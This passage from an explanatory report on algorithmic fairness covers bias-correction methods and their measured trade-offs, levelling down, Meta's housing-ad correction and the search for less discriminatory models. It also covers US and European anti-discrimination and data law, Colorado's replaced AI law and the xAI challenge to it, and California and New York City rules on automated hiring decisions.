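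Equalised odds is harder to achieve because false positive rates must match too. If the scores are less informative about one group, the method may have to add random mistakes to decisions about the other. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) notes more generally that adjusting the outputs cannot add information that the original predictions lack. The employer also needs to know each applicant's group when deciding, which exposes it to a claim of disparate treatment.

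### How the methods compare

*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight corrections on predictions about income, credit, reoffending, bank deposits and healthcare needs. The table gives average selection rates across 32 tests, each involving one protected characteristic. Adversarial debiasing corrects a model during training by using a second model to infer people's group from the first model's predictions, and penalising the first model when those inferences are correct.

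| Correction | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 34.8% | 14.1 points |
| Reweighing | 44.6% | 38.5% | 6.1 points |
| Adversarial debiasing | 46.2% | 35.4% | 10.8 points |
| Hardt and colleagues' method | 46.5% | 39.2% | 7.3 points |

Many of the additional people selected were unqualified. Hardt and colleagues' method raised the disadvantaged group's true positive rate from 60.5% to 63.1%, but it also raised the group's false positive rate from 22.9% to 28.7%. Reweighing achieved a higher true positive rate, 66.1%, and a lower false positive rate, 26.7%, than Hardt and colleagues' method.

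Another benchmark, *Where to Intervene?* (2026), found that corrections after training balanced fairness and accuracy better than corrections to the data in 72.8% of comparisons, and better than corrections during training in 79.2%. But it trained its models on artificial records designed to protect privacy, and used the better of two post-training methods in each comparison. *FairSelect* (2026), which used clinical and artificial data, found that combining methods generally produced larger average improvements than using one alone, but that the results depended heavily on context. A developer therefore has to test several corrections on the data at hand.

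The loss of accuracy can differ greatly even with the same correction and data. Narla applied separate thresholds to three models that predicted which law students would pass the bar exam. The racial gap in predictions fell by 96% to 97% for all three, but accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points for one model, 14.8 for another and only 1.0 for the third. On the COMPAS data and on US census data about income, accuracy fell by at most 3.5 points. Some of the loss was due to how the thresholds were chosen rather than to fairness. The corrected models gave equal weight to accuracy among people with and without the outcome, whereas the original models used a standard threshold.

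The correction was also more useful when the original gap was large. It narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap had exceeded 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it had been below 5. Most of the failures in the large-gap cases came from measuring very small groups. For example, the COMPAS test data contained only one Native American defendant. When Narla left out groups of fewer than 30 people, the correction narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 cases.

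### Do the improvements last?

A correction that works on the training population may fail when the population changes. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that some measures of fairness stay the same when groups' base rates change, while others can shift even if the model is unchanged.

In the hiring example, the model selects 80% of the qualified people in each group and 5% of the unqualified people in group B. If group B's base rate rises from 20% to 30% and the model's error rates stay the same, the employer selects 240 qualified and 35 unqualified people from the group. The true positive rates remain equal at 80%, but group B's selection rate rises from 20% to 27.5% and its precision from 80% to 87%, so precision is no longer equal between the groups.

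The relationship between features and outcomes can also change. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) trained models on census data from California to predict income, and tested them in 11 other states. Two standard corrections for equalised odds, one applied during training and one afterwards, missed the fairness target in every state. A method designed to stay stable when the population changes came closer, with similar or better accuracy. A firm that moves a corrected model to a new region therefore has to measure the disparity again.

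### Levelling down

An organisation can equalise outcomes by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other group. Philosophers call this levelling down. In the three-score example, raising only group A's threshold from 0.4 to 0.75 reduces its selection rate from 70% to 40%. Group B's rate stays at 22%, so the gap falls from 48 points to 18. Accuracy remains 78% because half the people who score 0.5 are qualified, so rejecting them all causes as many mistakes as selecting them all. The gap narrows with no loss of accuracy, but 300 people in group A lose a job offer, 150 of them qualified, and nobody in group B gains one.

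*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that levelling down is harmful because it takes something valuable from one group without giving it to another. Some might still defend it on strict egalitarian grounds or for its indirect benefits, but these are weak reasons to refuse loans or medical care to people who would otherwise have received them.

How often levelling down happens depends on the task. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies that found it in image and language models. In their own tests on tables of data, the corrections mostly transferred opportunities from one group to the other. They lowered the advantaged group's selection rate in 52% of cases and raised the disadvantaged group's in 64%.

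Narla's results for the online lender Lending Club show the risk of judging a correction only by the gap between groups. Before the correction, one model flagged borrowers in the lowest quarter of incomes as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. Afterwards the rates were almost equal, but the model flagged about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from under 4% overall. The true default rate was 20%. Part of the increase came from a change in how the model set its thresholds. A lender that refused everyone flagged would still have turned away many more poor borrowers than before.

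A developer can guard against this by adding a condition that no group may end up worse off. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) defines the condition as no group having a higher error than it had under the original model. Chen and colleagues applied a correction only to the disadvantaged group. That group gained, the advantaged group kept its selection rate, and the overall selection rate was about one percentage point higher than when they corrected both groups. A lender might be able to approve the extra loans, but an employer with a fixed number of vacancies could not make the extra hires.

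### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta's correction for housing advertisements in the United States has caused levelling down. The company built it under a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department that also required it to pay $115,054, then the maximum civil penalty.

The system compares each group's share of an advertisement's views with its share of all the advertisements shown to eligible users in the previous 30 days. It calculates what Meta calls the variance:

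variance = ½ × the sum of |eligible share − actual share| over all groups

If men and women each account for half of the eligible views, but an advertisement's views go 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users to bring the shares closer together. Under the agreed targets, the variance had to be 10% or less by sex for 91.7% of advertisements with at least 1,000 views, and 10% or less by estimated race for 81% of them.

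Imana and colleagues tested the system with 36 pairs of identical advertisements, labelling one in each pair as housing to switch on the correction. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it. There was less to correct for sex, since the variance was below 5% even without the correction in 15 of 18 pairs.

The correction also reduced the number of people each advertisement reached by 9.8% on average, and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.0%. In four of six closer comparisons, both groups saw the advertisement less often. Imana and colleagues then tried a simpler method. They divided the same budget equally between Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and ran a separate campaign for each. This generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost, so reducing the disparity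 did not require levelling down.

The targets have two weaknesses. They count views instead of people, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would satisfy them. They also give every advertisement equal weight, however many people see it. Using data on political advertisements, Imana and colleagues calculated that Meta could exempt the largest campaigns and still meet the 81% target, leaving 79% of all views uncorrected. They did not find that Meta had done this.

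Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, but the effect was much weaker. Without a correction, 60% to 65% of the users who saw an advertisement for a hair product were Black. Labelling it as a housing advertisement reduced the share to about 44%, but labelling it as a job or credit advertisement reduced it only to 55% to 60%. The Justice Department said that court oversight of the housing system would last until 27 June 2026.

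### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A developer can also train several models and compare them instead of correcting one. Many models may be about equally accurate but select different people, which researchers call model multiplicity. Emily Black and colleagues argue that the law should therefore require firms to make a reasonable search for a less discriminatory model, rather than leave the search to plaintiffs.

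In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) tested a simple search for a less discriminatory model. They retrained the same type of model up to 100 times on random samples of the training data, chose the version with the smallest gap between groups on a second set of people, and measured its performance on a third. With census data on income, the search narrowed the gap by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression and 1.0 for random forests, which combine many decision trees. The random forest's predictions also became slightly more useful, while the logistic regression's became slightly less useful. With a much smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, the search made no clear difference.

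Random retraining finds models with small disparities only by luck. Talia Gillis and colleagues developed a more direct method for lending models that add up weighted features. It searches for the weights that give the smallest disparity while keeping the false positive and false negative rates within set limits. It uses mixed-integer programming, a mathematical technique for finding the best solution among a huge number of possibilities.

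Either search can find a model that looks better on old data but does no better with new applicants. Laufer and colleagues give the extreme example of a rule that selects exactly the qualified people in the developer's original data and everybody who applied later. The rule is perfectly accurate on the first set and has no disparity on the second, but it is useless for hiring. They therefore propose that courts ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to be at least as accurate on future applicants, with a significantly smaller disparity. In their random forest test, the model they chose had the smallest disparity on new data only 37% of the time. A firm that searches in good faith may therefore reject a model that would have been fairer.

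Firms may object that accuracy makes the disparity unavoidable. Laufer and colleagues show that this is true only for extremely accurate models. Applied to ordinary accuracy, their result gives a simple limit:

highest accuracy with equal selection rates = 1 − (smaller group's share of applicants × difference in base rates)

For the hiring example, the limit is 1 − (0.5 × 0.3) = 85%. The original model is just above it at 86% accuracy, but an equally accurate model could have a gap of only 2 points instead of 30 if it selected all 500 qualified people from group A, and all 200 qualified people plus 280 unqualified ones from group B. No employer could build this model without already knowing who is qualified. The formula shows that a small gap is mathematically possible, but it does not show that a practical alternative exists.

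Finding the least discriminatory model can also take an impractical amount of computing. But Laufer and colleagues prove that a firm with complete information could efficiently find a close approximation. If the law requires an alternative to be noticeably better, the difficulty of finding the least discriminatory one is a poor excuse for not finding a better one.

The law is less clear about how much accuracy a firm must give up. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), some US courts have required an alternative to be "equally effective", while the EEOC has suggested "comparably effective". Courts have also accepted that an alternative may involve some administrative costs.

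In 2020 the lending platform Upstart agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its credit model, after a borrowers' group criticised its use of information about applicants' education. The monitor found lower approval rates for Black applicants and identified an alternative model with a smaller disparity. Upstart and the monitor still disagreed about whether the alternative was accurate enough when the monitorship ended in 2024. Even a lender that cooperates with a search for a less discriminatory model may therefore refuse to adopt one.

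Plaintiffs face a harder task, because they seldom have the model or enough data to train another. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate whether a better model exists without building it. A plaintiff would train as few as seven small models, measure how their prediction errors rise as their disparity falls, and use a formula to project that relationship to a model as large as the defendant's. The defendant would still have to provide a sample of its training data and estimates of the model's size and the amount of data used to train it. The method has been tested only on artificial data in that paper. It also requires each person's protected characteristic, so it could not make up for the missing ages in the Workday case.

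### Correcting the target or the data instead

Laufer and colleagues compared only models with the same target and training data. Changing either can make a much bigger difference. In the hospital study, predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of patients above the cut-off who were Black, with the same cut-off for every race.

Wrong labels can also make a useful correction appear to reduce accuracy. In the earlier example of biased supervisors, 80 of 100 people in group B with a certain background were qualified, but only 48 of them were labelled as qualified. If the employer rejects all 100, it makes 48 mistakes when judged against the labels. If a correction leads it to select them all, it makes 52. Measured accuracy falls, although the true number of mistakes drops from 80 to 20. A developer should check whether the labels are reliable before accepting that fairness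 reduces accuracy.

Better information about each person can help more than a lower threshold. When references were less reliable for group B, 380 of its members had a good one, and only 140 of them were qualified. An employer could select all 380 by lowering the group's threshold to 0.35. If it could instead make group B's references as reliable as group A's, 260 members of group B would have a good one, and 180 of them would be qualified. Compared with lowering the threshold, it would hire 40 more qualified people from group B and 160 fewer unqualified ones.

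Collecting better labels or features takes time and money, and a firm that buys its model may have no control over either. Accurate data also won't remove a gap that reflects real differences in qualifications. To narrow that gap, the employer would have to accept some unqualified applicants, reject some qualified ones, or help more people in group B become qualified before they apply.

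## May developers use race or sex to correct a model?

A developer usually has to know which group each person belongs to in order to make a model less discriminatory. US and European law both restrict how the developer may use that information. The restrictions depend largely on how directly a person's race or sex affects their own result.

| Use | Example | Effect of an applicant's own race or sex |
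|---|---|---|
| Testing a finished model | Comparing selection rates for men and women | None |
| Choosing among models | Training 100 models and adopting one with a smaller gap | None, though group totals determine which model everyone faces |
| Shaping training | Reweighing past workers, or limiting the gap during training | None at decision time, but group membership has changed the formula |
| Setting different thresholds | Requiring a score of 0.75 from group A and 0.4 from group B | Can change the decision |

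Legal risk generally rises down the table. Testing, the first use, changes nobody's result. Under the last use, a rejected group A applicant who scored 0.6 can show that the employer would have selected a member of group B with the same score. With the two uses in between, it is harder to tell who lost a job and whether race was the reason.

### Different thresholds in the United States

In 1991 Congress prohibited employers from adjusting scores on "employment related tests", or using different cutoffs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to "race-norming", the practice of grading people of different races by different standards. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) shows that the ban applies even when separate standards would predict better. Suppose a written exam predicts performance well for white firefighters but not for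 others, and a field test does the reverse. A city may not weight the written exam at 75% for white candidates and 25% for everyone else.

Courts have allowed one exception, for physical fitness tests. A federal appeals court accepted a standard of 30 push-ups for men and 14 for women because the two were equally demanding. That reasoning depends on physical differences between the sexes, so it offers little help to a developer correcting a hiring score.

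The ban may not cover every hiring model. Pauline Kim's *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) suggests that a program that reads CVs may not be an "employment test", because it sets applicants no tasks. The ban also does not cover age or disability, and it does not apply to lending. But Title VII's general prohibition on disparate treatment would still apply to an employer that used different thresholds by race or sex.

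### Is every race-conscious design disparate treatment?

Bent argues that limiting a model's racial gap during training is disparate treatment unless the employer can justify it. A developer who tells the program to pick good employees subject to a limit on the racial gap has given an instruction about race, whereas a model may find proxies without anyone intending it. If a rejected applicant obtained the program in a lawsuit, ran it again without the limit and was recommended for hiring, they would have unusually strong evidence that they were rejected because of their race.

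A good motive does not by itself justify a decision made because of race. New Haven threw out its promotion test to avoid liability, and it lost in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). Under that decision, an employer may act because of race only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would otherwise lose a disparate impact claim.

Under this standard, a large racial gap alone does not justify a correction, because the employer must also consider whether it could defend the model. If courts treat accurate prediction as a business necessity, the employer would probably win a disparate impact suit, so it could not use the fear of losing one to justify the correction. Weaker disparate impact law therefore leaves less room for voluntary correction, and the Justice Department's 2026 reading of Title VII would reduce that room further.

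Two later decisions have increased the risk. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court held that race-conscious admissions at two universities were unconstitutional. The case concerned higher education, but according to HR Dive (2026), lawyers expected it to discourage similar practices at work. The Court reasoned that admissions are zero-sum, so helping some applicants necessarily disadvantages others. Hiring is also zero-sum when an employer has a fixed number of vacancies.

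Some courts had required members of majority groups to produce extra evidence before they could claim discrimination. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), so a white or male applicant rejected by a corrected model can now sue on the same terms as anyone else. The Court did not decide whether correcting a model is discrimination.

Ho and Xiang had already warned in *Affirmative Algorithms* that the older university cases prohibited fixed numerical weights for race, which makes a formula more vulnerable to legal challenge than an official's overall judgement. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, they looked for another legal basis in cases on government contracts, where courts had long allowed explicit preferences. That basis would mainly help organisations with evidence of past discrimination to remedy.

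### The case for correcting a model before anyone is judged

Kim thinks Bent, Ho and Xiang should ask whether anyone has suffered discrimination before looking for a justification. US law does not forbid all awareness of race. Employers routinely collect demographic data, for example, and may advertise more widely to attract a more diverse pool of applicants.

Suppose supervisors rate Black workers below equally productive colleagues, and a developer removes those ratings from the training data. Some white applicants will do worse than under the old model, but they were never entitled to an unfair advantage. Kim takes the same view of collecting more data about a poorly represented group, and of changing what the hospital software predicts from cost to illness. None of these steps involves making a decision about an individual because of race.

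Kim also questions Bent's test of switching the correction off. Before considering race, a developer could build many different models, depending on the choice of data and features and partly on chance, and no single one is the correct baseline. Kim cites research by Emily Black and Matt Fredrikson in which removing one person from the training data could change the decision about somebody else. An applicant may therefore be unable to show which model they would otherwise have faced. Deborah Hellman, whose measure of unequal errors appeared earlier, also considers the supposed ban on using race in algorithms overstated, and thinks some uses are probably lawful and others are not.

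Kim's argument is strongest when the correction removes a known error, such as biased ratings. It is weaker when a company adds a limit on the racial gap to a finished model and keeps both versions, because the company has then created the baseline that Kim says is missing. Kim accepts that selecting a fixed percentage of each group would probably be unlawful, and regards the legality of automated corrections during training as uncertain. A developer is safer changing a model for a substantive reason, such as unreliable data, than to meet a target for the proportions selected. On that view, Pope and Sydnor's averaging method, which removes a postcode's proxy effect without aiming at any ratio, is easier to defend than requiring equal selection rates.

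Kim goes further and argues that a model may sometimes use race even when scoring an applicant, if a feature means different things in different groups, as the two-year employment gap did for men and women in the earlier example. But a model that used sex this way would give a man a lower score than a woman with the same history, which *Manhart* rules out even if the group averages are accurate. Courts are therefore unlikely to accept Kim's argument in hiring cases.

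It also matters whether an employer changes a test before or after people take it. In *Ricci*, the firefighters had studied for months for a test whose rules the city had announced. The Court distinguished discarding their results from considering, before a test takes place, how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. Applicants seldom prepare for a particular scoring model, so Kim sees little in *Ricci* to stop an employer from replacing one for future applicants. Bent agrees that an employer may discard a biased model but doubts that it may repair the model with a formula that uses race.

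### The withdrawn affirmative action guidance

An employer could once have defended some corrections as voluntary affirmative action. In 1979, the EEOC issued guidelines on when employers could consider race or sex to improve opportunities for minorities and women. According to Husch Blackwell, a plan had to address past or present discrimination, or imbalances in traditionally segregated jobs. It also had to be temporary, flexible and narrowly tailored, and it could not unnecessarily harm other workers.

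On 29 June 2026, the commission voted to withdraw the guidelines. In its announcement the next day, it said that they conflicted with the text of Title VII and with later Supreme Court decisions (EEOC, 2026). Employers that were sued had been able to argue in their defence that they had followed the guidelines in good faith. According to DirectEmployers (2026), an association of employers, this defence does not cover decisions made after the withdrawal, but earlier decisions keep whatever protection they had. The practical loss may be small, since the EEOC found no case in which a court had used the guidelines to protect an employer.

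The withdrawal did not change Title VII or overturn the two Supreme Court decisions that support voluntary affirmative action plans. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Court allowed a plan that reserved half the places in a training programme for Black workers. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), it allowed an employer to count sex as one factor in a promotion. The EEOC took no position on whether these decisions are still good law.

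Bent considers these two decisions the most promising defence for a race-aware model, although neither defines an affirmative action plan. A permanent limit on the racial gap, applied automatically to every vacancy, would fit poorly with the requirements that a plan be temporary and flexible. An employer relying on *Weber* in 2026 would also risk the current Supreme Court overruling it.

The government has withdrawn its affirmative action rules on race and sex for federal contractors, but DirectEmployers points out that contractors must still take affirmative action for disabled people and certain veterans.

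### Positive action in Europe

In Europe, a lower threshold for women would be direct discrimination against men unless it qualified as positive action, which is a measure to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected characteristic. The EU's equality directives permit but do not require member states to adopt such measures.

The Court of Justice has been wary of automatic preferences. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule in Bremen that always gave a woman priority over an equally qualified man where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule because officials assessed each candidate individually and could choose a man for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could give a post to a less qualified woman. A separate threshold resembles the Bremen rule because it works automatically. It also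 resembles the Swedish rule if the scores measure qualifications accurately, because it could then select a less qualified candidate.

The UK's Equality Act allows an employer to prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group over someone equally qualified, but not as a routine policy. In 2019 an employment tribunal ruled against Cheshire Police, which had treated 127 candidates who passed its selection process as equally qualified and then favoured some of them because of their protected characteristics. An employer that sorted scores into broad bands and applied a preference within each band would risk the same ruling.

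These limits apply only when an employer favours people because of a protected characteristic. An employer should not need the exception to remove biased labels or an unjustified proxy, because removing them helps it avoid indirect discrimination against the disadvantaged group.

### May a European developer hold the data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data on ethnicity, health, religion, sexual orientation and several other sensitive matters unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so a developer can test for disparities between men and women under the GDPR's ordinary rules. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that the prohibition also covers data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly, so a developer cannot avoid it by guessing ethnicity from surnames.

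Article 4a of the EU's AI Act contains an exception for correcting bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added it and has been in force since 27 July 2026. The new article replaced a narrower exception in Article 10(5), which was due to apply from 2 August 2026 and covered only developers of "high-risk" systems. Developers can use Article 4a now because it belongs to a part of the Act that already applies, although most duties for high-risk systems such as recruitment software do not begin until 2 December 2027.

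The new exception also covers deployers and systems that are not high-risk. An employer that bought its hiring model can therefore rely on it, as can the developer of a low-risk system that might still discriminate. All of them must meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
2. Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
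3. Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
4. No other party receives or accesses the data.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

Processing must also be "strictly necessary". Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the European Commission had proposed requiring only that it be necessary, but legislators rejected this weaker test. The EU's data protection authorities had advised legislators in January to keep the strict test, according to the National Law Review.

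The fourth condition could cause trouble when an employer holds applicants' ethnicity data and the developer holds the model. The employer cannot use this exception to send the data to the developer, so it would have to run the test itself. The deletion rule also makes Article 4a a poor basis for separate thresholds, which require each new applicant's ethnicity for as long as the model is in use. For deployers and for systems that are not high-risk, Article 4a permits testing but does not require it.

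UK law similarly allows organisations to process sensitive data to monitor equality of opportunity, but that rule does not cover processing it to make decisions about a particular person.

### Choosing between two equally accurate models

Suppose an employer has tested two hiring models on past data for two ethnic groups, A and B, with 1,000 people each. Neither model uses ethnicity as an input.

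| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 500 | 460 |
| Selected from group B | 200 | 240 |
| Qualified people among the 700 selected | 560 | 560 |
| Accuracy | 86% | 86% |
| Group B's selection rate divided by group A's | 0.40 | 0.52 |

The employer prefers Model 2 because its gap is smaller. Suppose that in group A, Model 2 rejects 90 people whom Model 1 selected and selects 50 whom Model 1 rejected. In group B, it rejects 20 whom Model 1 selected and selects 60 whom Model 1 rejected. Switching to Model 2 would then hurt some people in each group and help others.

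In the United States, someone in the position of the 90 could argue that the employer chose Model 2 "because of" its effect on a racial group, which is how *Feeney* defines intent. The employer could reply that it applied the same formula to everyone and that Model 1 excluded more of group B without finding any more qualified people. The employer has the better argument if it chose the model before scoring any applicants. Even Bent accepts that New Haven could have changed the weights of its written and oral tests at the design stage, if the new weights were equally valid and likely to produce a smaller disparity. When an employer's practice has a disparate impact, Title VII makes the employer liable for refusing a less discriminatory alternative, so it would be strange if adopting one were unlawful.

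The risk is greater if the employer scores its current applicants with both models and chooses between them after seeing who would get the jobs, which is much closer to what New Haven did. It is also greater if the employer keeps generating models until one reaches a fixed ratio. Bent notes that such a search could pass for repeated testing of neutral methods, but that it invites comparison with a quota. In 2022, Kim found no case that directly addressed the legality of these corrections, and *SFFA* and *Ames* have since given challengers more legal support.

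European law supports the choice more clearly. An employer that kept Model 1 would struggle to prove that the model's greater disadvantage to group B was necessary when an equally accurate alternative was available. A rejected member of group A might cite *CHEZ* and argue that the employer acted for reasons relating to ethnic origin. A court would probably answer that the employer had removed an unjustified disadvantage without giving anyone a preference.

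The harder part for the European employer is comparing the groups at all. It could compare men and women using the records it already holds, subject to the GDPR's ordinary rules. But to compare ethnic groups under Article 4a, it would first have to establish that it could not detect the gap between 0.40 and 0.52 with synthetic or anonymised data.

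## Do required audits, notices and human review work?

Few rejected applicants can prove discrimination in court, so some governments have imposed duties that apply before anyone sues. Depending on the law, companies must test their models for disparities, tell people that the models are in use, explain the results, or offer human review of decisions. Colorado adopted the most ambitious American law of this kind but replaced it before it took effect.

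### Colorado's first law

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as any use of an AI system that results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic. These characteristics included race, sex, age, disability, reproductive health and limited proficiency in English. The word "unlawful" tied the definition to existing law. The bill exempted some uses from the definition, including systems used solely to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

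The law mainly required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination. It covered systems that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other important matters. Deployers had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact at least once a year. A developer that learned its system had probably caused discrimination had 90 days to tell the state attorney general and every known deployer. If a company met all the requirements, the law presumed that it had taken reasonable care, although the attorney general could try to prove otherwise.

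The impact assessments might still have missed serious problems, because the law let each deployer choose its own metrics. For example, a hospital that checked its software's scores only against patients' costs could have reported no racial bias.

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado’s Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. He and the technology industry worried that it would inhibit innovation. Legislators later postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

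### The constitutional challenge

Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the language model Grok, sued to block the law on 9 April 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) sets out its four arguments:

1. The law violates free speech by forcing xAI to retrain Grok to reflect the state's view of fairness.
2. It regulates business outside Colorado, because it applies to any system that affects even one resident.
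3. Terms such as "reasonable care" are too vague to follow.
4. The diversity exemption denies people equal protection.

The Justice Department (2026) joined the case on 24 April, relying only on equal protection. It argued that the duty of care compels discrimination, because a company would have to adjust its model with race or sex in mind to avoid an unintended disparity. In zero-sum decisions such as hiring, it said, this would mean discriminating against other groups. It also argued that the diversity exemption authorises discrimination.

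The first argument overstates what the law required. A disparity that a company can justify is not unlawful, so statistics alone would not have met the definition. Companies can also reduce many disparities by fixing a poor target or faulty labels, without favouring anyone. But a cautious company might have gone further to avoid an investigation, which is why the Supreme Court warned about quotas in *Inclusive Communities*.

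The exemption was also narrower than the department described. It covered using AI to widen a pool of candidates, not to choose among them, and it only removed that use from the state law's own definition of discrimination. Title VII would still have applied to an employer that hired by race. The department's better point is that a state needs a strong justification for any rule that treats racial preferences more leniently when they promote diversity.

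No court has decided these questions. On 27 April the parties obtained an order suspending enforcement while legislators considered a new bill. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars the attorney general from opening investigations into violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session.

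### What replaced it

In March, Polis had already published a plan to drop bias audits and detailed mitigation plans and to focus on transparency. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the governor's office claimed broad support from industry and consumer advocates. On 14 May, Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

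| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None |
| Yearly impact assessment | Required | Not required |
| Notice before a decision | To each person | A prominent public notice is enough |
| After an unfavourable decision | Main reasons, the system's role, and the type and source of data | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the system's role, with more detail on request |
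| Correcting personal data | Yes | Yes, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, as far as commercially reasonable |

The first law already included notices, correction and human review, so the second mostly removes duties. It does add a detailed definition of meaningful review and a rule for dividing fault between developers and deployers. Companies must also keep records for three years, which may help people who sue under the discrimination laws still in force.

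The case for the new law is that companies can comply more easily with specific disclosure duties than with a general duty to prevent discrimination. A person who learns that a lender used the wrong income figure can also have it corrected. But an explanation of one decision does not show how a model treats a group, and the new law drops the earlier requirement to check for that.

The privacy group EPIC objected to the loss of the preventive duties. Its *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) adds that many likely users of automated decisions are exempt and that individuals cannot sue under the law. The exemptions affect two of the best-documented types of algorithmic bias. The law does not treat advertising as a consequential decision, so it would not cover how Facebook chooses who sees a job advertisement. It also exempts most medical decisions by hospitals, including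 decisions like those of the software that underestimated Black patients' needs.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, companies will have 60 days to correct a violation before the state can sue, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. For the first budget year, legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 and assumed the work would take two-fifths of one full-time employee's hours.

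### Colorado's unfinished rules

The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. A first draft, published in August, would require companies to give the principal reasons for an unfavourable outcome, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026). The new statute does not expressly require this.

The law applies only if a model's output "materially influences" a decision, and a company can always say that its staff made up their own minds. A revised draft in October therefore presumes influence if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the final decision agreed with it. A company can rebut the presumption, for example with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information.

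The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) objected that this confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as an accurate model. The Chamber also asked for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules are published. The department had offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations".

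Business groups from technology, banking and other industries raised similar concerns about timing at a hearing on 26 October, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC and two other advocacy groups complained instead that the draft gave deployers ways to avoid responsibility.

After the state adopts the final rules, xAI has 28 days to ask the court for an injunction. If the court ruled on 1 June 2027, for example, the attorney general could not pursue any violation on or before 15 June. The law will therefore take effect while enforcement is still halted. EPIC expects that some or all of xAI's claims may now be moot, because the replacement law removed many of the provisions xAI challenged. Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold* reports that Griswold won the November election for attorney general, so she will decide how to enforce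 the remaining provisions.

### California's choice between opting out and appealing

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover fewer companies than Colorado's law, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). They apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

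The California rules also cover fewer systems. They apply only if a business uses a system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employer whose recruiters really do this falls outside the California rules, but Colorado's law may still apply if the output influences their decisions.

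The California rules give more protection to the people they do cover. The business must tell them in advance how the system works and what would happen if they opted out. They can later find out how the system processed their information. The business must also let them either opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it.

An employer or college need not offer an opt-out or appeal for a system that only assesses a candidate's ability to perform in a job or course, as long as the system works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relies on this exception has a good reason to test its model, since it may have to show that the exception applies. California's separate employment regulations require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, so less evidence should be lost before a rejected applicant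 sues.

### What New York City's audits measure

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using a tool.

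The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool selects candidates, this is the ratio of selection rates used in the four-fifths rule. Including combinations is a strength, as the earlier example of Black women applicants showed.

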